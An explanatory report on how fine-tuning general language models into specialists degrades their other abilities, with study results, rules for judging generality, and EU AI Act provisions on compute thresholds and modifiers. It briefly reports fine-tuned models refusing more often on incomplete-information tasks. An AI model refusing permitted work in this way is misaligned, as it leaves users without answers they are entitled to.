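Some of the largest drops in *CapTrack* are in style. Instruction fine-tuning on legal data cut the length measure by 39.3 percent for Gemma and 35.8 percent for Llama, and both models used bullet points, tables and other formatting much less often. Giving shorter answers doesn't mean a model has lost an ability, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may suit a particular product.

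Other behavioural changes could lower an ability score. On tasks with incomplete information, Gemma's willingness to answer fell by 54.9 percent and Llama's by 17.5 percent, as both refused more often. Coverage of relevant information also fell, by 18.5 percent for Gemma and 14.1 percent for Llama. A tester who marks refusals and incomplete answers as wrong would count these changes as lost knowledge.

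Execution held up better on average. Llama's instruction-following score fell by 13.5 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the other families. Scores for keeping track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6 percent for Llama and 10.2 percent for Gemma. Tool use was mostly stable, although Llama's score fell by 7.2 percent, mainly because of tasks that needed calls over several turns. Single-turn tests would miss most of these losses.

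Some scores recovered when DPO followed instruction fine-tuning. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5 to 1.7 percent, and its coverage of relevant information ended 4.8 percent above the parent model's. This shows that the losses were reversible, but it is weak evidence that the abilities were only suppressed, because 126,000 examples are enough to teach a model a good deal from scratch.

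### Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning

Harmon and colleagues made the widest comparison of released models, covering almost 30 combinations of model and training. They divided their 12 benchmarks into nearly 100 subjects and grouped these into nine areas, such as common sense, culture, and science and technology.

One study of continued pretraining compared Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math with the general models they were built from. It found low to moderate forgetting across all the areas tested. Forgetting was significantly greater in the mathematics models than in the coding models, and it was lower in larger models. Few of the models' other abilities improved.

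The difference between mathematics and coding may partly reflect the test conditions. Harmon and colleagues allowed most models 32,000 tokens, but limited the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math to 4,000. They also generated answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so some of the forgetting they counted will be answers that changed by chance. If small models change their answers more often, this would exaggerate the advantage of large ones.

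They also tested models that developers had trained on reasoning by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Those made from raw models gained a lot in mathematics and logic and generally forgot little, although their losses were moderate in knowledge and large in culture. Overall, these losses are much milder than those Tang and colleagues found in their mathematics and coding models. The two studies used different models, but the contrast is what one would expect if reasoning training harms instruction following and ordinary conversation more than it harms exam knowledge.

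Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, started with raw Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on about 100 billion tokens, 60 percent of them legal. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on 500,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on legal tasks alone. They checked general ability with GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH-500, and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions.

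Reinforcement learning raised all nine scores (three tests for each of three model sizes) by 0.6 to 7.9 points. Li and colleagues think that practice in strict legal reasoning improved the models' reasoning in general. A simpler explanation for the C-Eval gains is that one of the reinforcement-learning tasks, a set of legal multiple-choice questions with 16 options, may have taught the models to finish their reasoning and give a clear choice.

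In either case, the gains are relative to the previous stage of training. Li and colleagues don't report scores for the original Qwen3 models on these tests, so their figures can't support the claim that the finished models preserved their general abilities. A model that lost 15 points in the first two stages and recovered 5 in the third would show the same pattern.

### The main figures together

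In the table below, changes in points are differences between percentage scores, while relative changes are shares of the parent's score.

| Study | Parent and training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, LoRA on German law | MMLU | −0.6 points |
| Bashir and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA on German law | MMLU | −1.0 point |
| Zhan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA on marking names | Four tests without DROP | −4.3 to −1.7 points |
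| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA on marking names | Four tests without DROP | −2.5 to +3.0 points |
| *HyperRepair* | Two raw models, LoRA on three held-out datasets | 15 benchmarks | Relative loss above 6.6% before repair |
| Tang and colleagues | 16 pairs, supervised training on mathematics or code | Nine general results | −23.7 points on average |
| Tang and colleagues | Three pairs, supervised training on nutrition | Two general results | −75.8 points on average |
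| Thede and colleagues | Llama, instruction fine-tuning on law | Other languages | Relative loss up to 29.4% |
| Thede and colleagues | Gemma, instruction fine-tuning on law | Knowledge and skills | Relative loss of 11.3% |
| Harmon and colleagues | Raw Qwen2.5 models, continued pretraining on code or mathematics | 12 benchmarks | Low to moderate forgetting, limited gains |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3 models, legal reinforcement learning | Three general tests | +0.6 to +7.9 points over the previous stage |

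### Which factors predict the loss

Comparing rows in this table can't show why one specialist lost more than another, because the parent model, data, training and tests all differ between rows. A controlled comparison changes only one of these.

#### Training method

The best-supported factor is the training method. In *CapTrack*, scores fell by an average of 12.7 percent after instruction fine-tuning and 2.4 percent after DPO. The two methods had used different data, so Thede and colleagues ran DPO again under matched conditions, and scores still fell by only 2.7 percent. These averages include changes in style, so they are a poor estimate of lost ability, but the gap also appears in competence. Llama's reasoning score, for example, fell by 8.2 percent after instruction fine-tuning and 1.2 percent after DPO.

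In the comparison described in the first section, Shenfeld and colleagues found that models lost less of their other abilities after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The models had reached similar accuracy on the new task, so the smaller loss wasn't simply a result of learning less. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after both methods, but they compared released models whose developers had used different data and settings. Shenfeld and colleagues' controlled comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of the training method, though it comes from one small parent model.

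#### Domain and variety of the data

Further training can evidently make a model lose some of its abilities even when the new material is broad. To test whether the narrowness of legal data explained the losses in *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues trained the medium-sized models on samples from Tulu 3, a large collection of general instructions and preferences, in the same amounts and with the same settings. General data did no better overall than legal data. It caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning, and less when questions were reworded. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

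The order of the training data can matter. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same 10 billion tokens of legal text in different orders and mixtures, and tracked how well it predicted text from Chinese Wikipedia. Training on the most unfamiliar legal text by itself did lasting damage, so they recommend mixing in some familiar text throughout. The comparison was controlled, but it measured word prediction in a small model, and the effect on test scores may differ.

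#### Amount of data

Evidence on how the amount of training data affects forgetting is weaker. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting when developers gave instruction-tuned models a small amount of reasoning training. With large amounts, the results varied, and no single factor explained them. The study used released models, which also differed in other ways.

#### LoRA rank

The rank of a LoRA module sets the size of its added matrices, and so how much training can change the model. Thede and colleagues varied the rank at a fixed learning rate and found that higher ranks led to larger gains on legal tasks but also more forgetting. Rank can't predict forgetting across studies, though. Zhan and colleagues used a rank of 256 and Bashir and colleagues used a rank of 16, yet both found small losses on most tests.

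Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off when they blended a specialist's weights with its parent's. Mixing in more of the parent reduced forgetting, but the model also kept less of what it had learned about law. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting grows as a specialist's outputs move away from its parent's.

#### Learning rate

The learning rate is the size of each training step, and there is a theoretical reason to expect it to matter. Li and colleagues approximate the effect of one step on the model's error on older material as

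change in error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new) + (η²/2) × c

Here η is the learning rate, and g_old and g_new are the gradients of the error on the old and new material. The product of the gradients is positive when a step that helps with the new material also helps with the old. The last factor, c, measures how sharply the error on the old material curves in the direction of the step. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but quarters the second, so when curvature causes most of the damage, each smaller step does much less harm. Training may then need more steps, which would offset some of the benefit.

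*HyperRepair* cites work by Lin and colleagues (2026) as showing that smaller learning rates can reduce the damage. Bashir and colleagues' low rate of 0.00001 is consistent with this, but they used it for every model, so their results don't test the claim.

#### Model size and family

Evidence that larger models forget less is mixed. Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models after both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size, although small models lost more of their ability to cite sources. Their 80-billion-parameter Qwen model also has a different architecture from the smaller ones, so differences between them may not be due to size alone.

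Li and colleagues' results are just as uneven. Adding a continued-pretraining stage before supervised fine-tuning lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 62.6 to 49.0 percent, raised the 4-billion-parameter model's from 74.7 to 77.7, and left the 8-billion-parameter model's almost unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacked room for both old and new knowledge. Larger size did not help consistently, though, since on C-Eval the same stage lowered the largest model's score by 4.2 points and raised the middle one's by 17.8.

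In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, varying model size, LoRA rank and amount of data one at a time to separate their effects. Model size hardly mattered on the kinds of experiment used in training, but larger models predicted clearly better on new experiments. These results show how far a new skill extends, not how well a model keeps its old ones. Adding general tests to the same design would measure that as well.

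A model's family may predict how much it loses in fine-tuning better than its size does. With identical training settings, Qwen lost less than Llama or Gemma on most of *CapTrack*'s measures, though not in other languages. This ranking could change with different settings, because a setting that suits one family may be too harsh for another.

### How the design of the studies affects the estimates

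Researchers who build a specialist, as Bashir and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and Li and colleagues did, usually want to show that its useful general skills survived. They have reason to choose settings that preserve those skills, and a specialist that is useless outside its domain is less attractive to publish. This biases the estimated loss downwards. Researchers who propose a cure for forgetting, as in Tang and colleagues' study and *HyperRepair*, have the opposite incentive, because a larger loss leaves more for their method to recover.

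Testing only a few fields also tends to understate the loss. Bashir and colleagues used only science and exam questions, and Li and colleagues used only mathematics and Chinese exams, so neither group would have detected a loss in programming, long conversations or tool use. Narrow testing can occasionally overstate the loss instead, when the tests happen to cover the abilities that suffered most. For example, averaging only Tang and colleagues' two nutrition tests would greatly exaggerate the general loss.

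The measured loss usually looks too large because most of these researchers tested each model with one standard set-up, which may no longer suit the specialist. They didn't try several prompts or a little further training to see whether a missing ability would return. The main exception is when the parent is a raw pretrained model tested without worked examples, which underestimates the parent's abilities and makes the loss look too small.

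These biases don't predictably cancel out. For the German-law Gemma, the most likely error is a missed loss in an untested field, and running *CapTrack*'s multilingual and multi-turn tests would be a good first check. For the coding specialist that lost 73.4 points in conversation, the most likely error is that the loss is overstated, and giving it a few worked examples of ordinary conversation would be the easiest way to check.

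## Reporting the result and judging whether the specialist is still general

Testers usually report their results to people who weren't there for the tests, such as a buyer, a regulator or another tester who wants to repeat the work. One page is enough to give these readers the scores and the set-up, which they need just as much because a different prompt, parent model or level of quantisation could have changed the results.

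### A one-page report

The table below can serve as a form, with its last column filled in for a contract assistant. Everything in that column is invented, as are the scores in the table after it.

| Item | What to record | Contract assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | Service, bare model or further-trained copy; version, dates and every component present | Bare model, version 2.1, 8-bit weights; no system prompt, filters or tools; 1 to 12 September |
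| Domain line | In-domain tasks, near off-task fields and the date of the list | In-domain: drafting, summarising and checking contracts, and questions on contract law. Near off-task: tax. List written on 25 August |
| Parent | Exact checkpoint and who named it, or a stand-in labelled as one | Instruction-tuned checkpoint named by the company, also at 8 bits |
| Tests | Size, format, excluded questions and checks for leaks | 1,000 new four-option questions each on tax, history and chemistry; 500 programming problems with hidden tests; 500 instructions that a program can check |
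| Effort | Prompts, examples, length limit, tries and further training, for both models | Five prompts per model, compared on separate questions; three worked examples; 8,000 tokens; one try. Then LoRA training on 50 examples per field, average of three runs |
| Not tested | Fields, languages and kinds of task left out | Other languages, tool use, images, long conversations, long tasks |

The results go underneath, field by field:

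| Field | Parent (%) | Specialist (%) | Signed difference (95% interval) | Questions lost / gained (%) | Specialist after 50 examples (%) | Recovered share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 64 | 70 | +6 (+3 to +9) | 6 / 12 | – | – |
| History | 75 | 73 | −2 (−4 to 0) | 7 / 5 | – | – |
| Chemistry | 70 | 58 | −12 (−15 to −9) | 17 / 5 | 62 | 31 |
| Following instructions | 80 | 62 | −18 (−22 to −14) | 22 / 4 | 77 | 83 |
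| Programming | 60 | 33 | −27 (−31 to −23) | 30 / 3 | 54 | 75 |

After the same training, the parent scored 71 percent in chemistry, 80 in following instructions and 61 in programming, and the recovered shares are based on those scores. There is no recovered share for tax, because the specialist beat its parent there, or for history, because a 2-point loss is too small to give a stable figure.

The form has no row for an average across fields because the average depends on which tests are included. The five differences average −10.6 points, but adding a second programming test with the same 27-point loss would change the average to −13.3 for the same model.

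The numbers support this sentence: "With its system prompt and filters removed, version 2.1 answered 58 percent of 1,000 four-option chemistry questions correctly, 12 points below its parent and 33 points above guessing."

After contract training, the model's programming score fell by 45 percent, from 60 to 33, but training on 50 problems recovered three-quarters of the lost points. At least some of the ability was probably still in the model, though the tester can't say how much without a control model. These results therefore don't support the claim that contract training erased almost half of the model's programming ability.

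### Turning field scores into a verdict

Some readers need a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is general-purpose. Burden and colleagues propose two kinds of rule for deciding this, both using the model's ability levels on the ADeLe scales. One compares the average level with a threshold. The other sets a pass mark for each ability and counts the passes.

Before either step, they exclude models that can't take instructions for varied tasks, whether as text, speech or worked examples. This would arguably rule out a model that can output only document codes, even if the probabilities it assigns to exam answers still show some knowledge.

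For n ability levels x₁ to xₙ, the three averages are:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ)

The geometric mean penalises a weak field more than the arithmetic mean does, and the harmonic mean penalises it most. Suppose one specialist has levels of 4.8 in attention and search, 5.2 in comprehension and expression, 4.2 in conceptualisation and abstraction, and 2.2 in quantitative and logical reasoning. Another has 4.1, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.0. With a threshold of 4.0, the rules give these verdicts:

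| Rule | Uneven specialist | Even specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 4.10, general | 4.05, general |
| Geometric mean | 3.90, not general | 4.05, general |
| Harmonic mean | 3.66, not general | 4.05, general |
| At least three of four abilities pass | 3 pass, general | 4 pass, general |
| All four abilities pass | 3 pass, not general | 4 pass, general |

The uneven specialist has the higher arithmetic mean but fails under three of the five rules. If its reasoning level fell to zero, its arithmetic mean would still be 3.55, but its geometric mean would be zero.

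Whether the uneven specialist should count as general depends on what the verdict is for. If the verdict is meant to show whether the model can do a wide range of tasks, one weak ability out of four shouldn't decide it, and the three-of-four rule is sensible. Burden and colleagues suggest that rule as one possible approach, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. If someone intends to rely on the model for everything, a rule that penalises weak fields makes more sense. Either way, the tester should choose the rule before seeing the scores and publish the whole profile with the verdict.

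### A trial on 15 models

Burden and colleagues applied these rules to the 15 models from the original ADeLe study. The averaging method made very little difference. OpenAI's o1, for example, had arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19. They conclude that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

Their published scores support an even stronger statement about these models. At every threshold from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.25, the three means give the same verdict for all 15 models. The threshold itself matters far more:

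| Threshold | Models that pass, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 3.00 | 8 |
| 3.50 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 5 |
| 4.00 | 4 |
| 4.25 | 3 |
| 4.50 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 halves the number of models that count as general-purpose. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to policymakers, but they write that 4.0 seems to match what users and experts intuitively regard as general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that meets it.

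The paper's table contradicts the example. It gives GPT-4o an arithmetic mean of 3.90, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84, all below 4.0. The text refers to a chart that shows whether each model passes or fails at each of the 17 thresholds, with a separate panel for each mean. If the chart uses the table's scores, GPT-4o should pass at 3.75 and fail at 4.00 in all three panels. Either the text or the table is wrong, or the text counts 3.90 as close enough to 4.

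The discrepancy weakens the case for a threshold of 4.0. According to the table, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, passes with 4.13, while GPT-4o fails. Few users would call the smaller model more general. The four abilities do not include knowledge, which may explain part of the result.

The finding about averages doesn't apply to specialists, which the trial didn't include. Burden and colleagues note that the three means would differ more for models with a pronounced weakness. Specialists are the most likely to have one, as the uneven example shows.

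Any threshold also creates a problem for models close to it, and Burden and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this. A model with a true mean of 3.9, measured with a standard error of 0.1, will pass a threshold of 4.0 in about 16 percent of tests. A company that ran five independent tests and reported only the best would have a 58 percent chance of showing a pass. A company that wanted to avoid the label could instead report the worst. A report should therefore include every run, and "too close to call" should be an acceptable verdict.

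### The EU's definition

In the European Union, whether a specialized model is still general has legal consequences. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties since 2 August 2026.

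Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider places it on the market. Others must also be able to integrate it into a variety of systems. The definition mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical feature, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

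The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that companies can apply without running any benchmarks. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs;
- it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

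According to the Commission, developers typically use about 10²³ FLOP to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now, partly because it is easy to check.

The test is only indicative. In exceptional cases, a model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if it has both qualities. What a model can still do outside its task is evidence of whether either exception applies.

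The Commission gives examples of models that exceed 10²³ FLOP but fall outside the definition if they can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. They include models for transcribing speech, sharpening images and playing chess. In every example, the developer trained the model specifically for one kind of task, and none is a general language model that someone later specialized.

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a sound-effects generator that can produce speech but can't stay consistent through a short conversation. The Commission would still treat it as narrow if sound effects are all it does well. An off-task ability must therefore reach some level of competence to count toward generality, but the guidelines don't set a minimum score.

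In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers that predates the guidelines, the European Commission stated that models "fine-tuned, or otherwise modified to be particularly good at a specific task" may also have significant generality. A company therefore can't take its model outside the rules just by showing that it tuned the model for contracts. The word "may" also means that tuning doesn't prove that a model is general, so its remaining abilities still count.

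### When a modifier becomes the provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model also has to determine whether it legally becomes the provider of a new model. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the European Commission's guidelines, it does if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

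A rough formula for the training compute of a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose the contract assistant's parent has 12 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of this is 2.9 × 10²³. If the company fine-tunes all the weights once on 24,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, it uses

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10⁶) = 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

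It could repeat the training more than 160,000 times before reaching the threshold. Because both calculations use the same number of parameters, the rule amounts to comparing token counts. The continued pretraining in *LegalOne* used about 100 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning, but it would exceed the threshold only if the parent model had been trained on fewer than 300 billion tokens.

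According to Freshfields, if the company doesn't know and can't estimate the compute used to train the parent model, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a parent with systemic risk (a category for the most advanced models) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For the 12-billion-parameter parent, this substitute would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a ninth of the real threshold, so a company has some reason to find out the actual training compute.

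A company that crosses the threshold has lighter duties than the original provider and has to document only the modification and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The FAQ says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed a third of the compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) instead describes a case-by-case assessment, in which a modifier that exceeds a third is generally presumed to be a provider. These accounts leave some doubt about whether a company becomes a provider when a small modification greatly changes the model's abilities.

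The rule doesn't apply when the original developer makes the specialist. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, says such work never produces a new model. Two legal-assistant models with identical weights could therefore differ in legal status depending on who fine-tuned them, even though their footprints would be the same.

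### Changes since July 2025

The compute criterion appears to be unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dated 30 July 2026, still gives it as 10²³ FLOP. The update gives two dates for the guidelines, 18 July 2026 and 28 April 2026, but the Commission's own document is dated 18 July 2025. The update describes no revised criterion that would explain the later dates.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown reports that it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. None of the changes in Mayer Brown's summary affects the definition of a general-purpose model.

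The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has also published answers to questions about modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to keep doing so after August 2026. It plans to use its formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

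The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it may change its approach and may take benchmarks into account in future. If it does, measurements like those in the contract assistant's report would matter more directly than they do under a compute threshold.

### Compute, data and update size as cheap substitutes

Running a full set of off-task tests takes time and money, so a regulator might prefer to estimate how much a model has changed by looking at how its developer modified it. Pacchiardi and colleagues list several possible proxies, including the cost of the modification, the compute used, the amount and variety of the data, and the size of the weight update.

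#### Compute

Total training compute can't show that a model has become narrower. Fine-tuning adds to the total, so a specialist's total is always at least as high as its parent's, even if the specialist has lost every ability outside its field. Counting only the compute used for the modification avoids this problem, but Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some methods, such as LoRA, need less compute than others to change a model. In their scheme, neither compute nor data applies to quantisation, even though quantisation can degrade performance.

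Model size, one of the two main factors in training compute, is an unreliable guide to ability across model families. In the trial on 15 models, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 4.13, while Llama 3.1 405B, with about 29 times as many parameters, averaged 3.73.

#### Data

The number of training examples is no better as a guide. In the studies described earlier, nearly 24,000 questions about German law barely changed a general exam score, while ten examples wiped out a chat model's safety score. These studies used different models and tests, so they don't isolate the effect of the amount of data. But a regulator would have to apply a single limit to cases that vary just as much.

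The variety of the data sounds more promising, but in *CapTrack* general instructions caused about as much forgetting as legal data.

#### Update size

LoRA rank, a rough measure of how much the weights change, tracked forgetting within *CapTrack* but not across studies, even though larger weight changes should change behaviour more.

The best predictor so far is the KL divergence between the specialist's outputs and its parent's, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in *RL's Razor*. Computing it takes less work than a full set of tests, but it requires running both models, so it is closer to a small measurement than to a record of the training. Even a link this strong leaves a lot of uncertainty. If losses vary among specialists with a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.71), or 5.4 points. A specialist with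 a predicted loss of 8 points could then have lost 18 points or none.

#### Validating a proxy

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose a proxy without experiments, and they propose a protocol for each method of modification:

1. Choose the measures that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
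4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If the measures predict the movement well enough, set a limit on them that corresponds to the chosen limit on the profile.

They suggest starting with the most common methods, such as LoRA fine-tuning, distillation (training a model to imitate another) and quantisation. As an example, they describe quantising three older language models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and testing each version. They propose this protocol for finding a link but report no results, so they have not shown that one exists.

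A trial for LoRA would be a substantial project, because three parent models, four amounts of data, three learning rates and two runs of each combination would produce 72 specialists to test. The researchers should keep one model family out of the analysis and check whether the proxy predicts that family's losses, because *CapTrack* found large differences between families under identical training.

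The proposed protocol is also limited as a measure of narrowness because its L1 distance counts gains and losses alike. The experiments would have to predict the signed change in each ability instead. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that direction matters, because adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them.

Until someone completes such a study, these proxies are useful mainly for deciding which specialists to test first.

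### Judging by capability or by deployment

A broad footprint doesn't determine how strictly to treat a service. The contract assistant's model may get 58 percent of chemistry questions right, but suppose the service on sale answers only 30 of 1,000 and gets 18 right. Its usable off-task ability in chemistry is then 1.8 percent. A judgement of the service would start from 58 percent if based on capability, or 1.8 percent if based on deployment.

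The case for judging a model by its capability is that its weights outlast the product around them, and another company may build something different on the same model. The AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the rules for models apply regardless of their eventual use, while the rules for AI systems depend on the context of use. Judging a model once also means that the companies building on it don't each have to repeat the work.

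The argument for judging a model by its deployment is that harm usually depends on use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that uses a general chat system to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it made no technical changes. Capability tests before and after would give identical results, so they would not detect the change that matters most to the applicants.

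Deployment can be harder to classify than in this example. In another of CERRE's cases, human-resources staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates but still rank the candidates by hand, and it is less clear whether this counts as high-risk use. CERRE also considers assistants that can plan and use tools. These assistants might start a high-risk activity that no one deployed them for.

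Intended purpose depends heavily on what the provider writes. Mayer Brown describes draft guidance from May 2026 under which regulators would look at instructions, sales material and technical documents. If these present a system as broadly applicable and don't exclude high-risk uses, it would count as high-risk. This gives companies a reason to describe their products narrowly. A service test can show whether the product matches the description.

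The two approaches need different measurements:

| | Judging by capability | Judging by deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Bare model, then a copy with short further training | Service with its real prompt, filters and tools |
| Main figures | Levels by field, differences from the parent, recovered share | Share of off-task requests answered, usable off-task ability |
| Other evidence | Parent checkpoint and training history | Instructions, sales material and records of actual use |
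| When to test again | After a change to the weights | After a change to the prompt, filters, tools, model or users |

Records of actual use are the hardest item for an outsider to get, and no test can replace them. A tester can show that a contract assistant will rank job applicants when asked, but would need the company's logs to find out whether anyone asks it to.

Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a possible compromise, adding a propensity profile to the capability profile. For the contract assistant, it might record how readily the bare model answers questions outside contract law. This would help explain why two models with the same abilities behave differently in similar products. They leave this to future work. A propensity profile would still describe the model and not the service, whose prompt can override many of the model's tendencies.

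For now, someone assessing a claim that a service is narrow should ask for both reports. If the bare model is broad and the service refuses nearly everything off-task, the service is accurately described as a restricted product built on a general model. The restriction may be adequate for current customers, but a regulator deciding what duties the model's provider should have would still need the capability figures.
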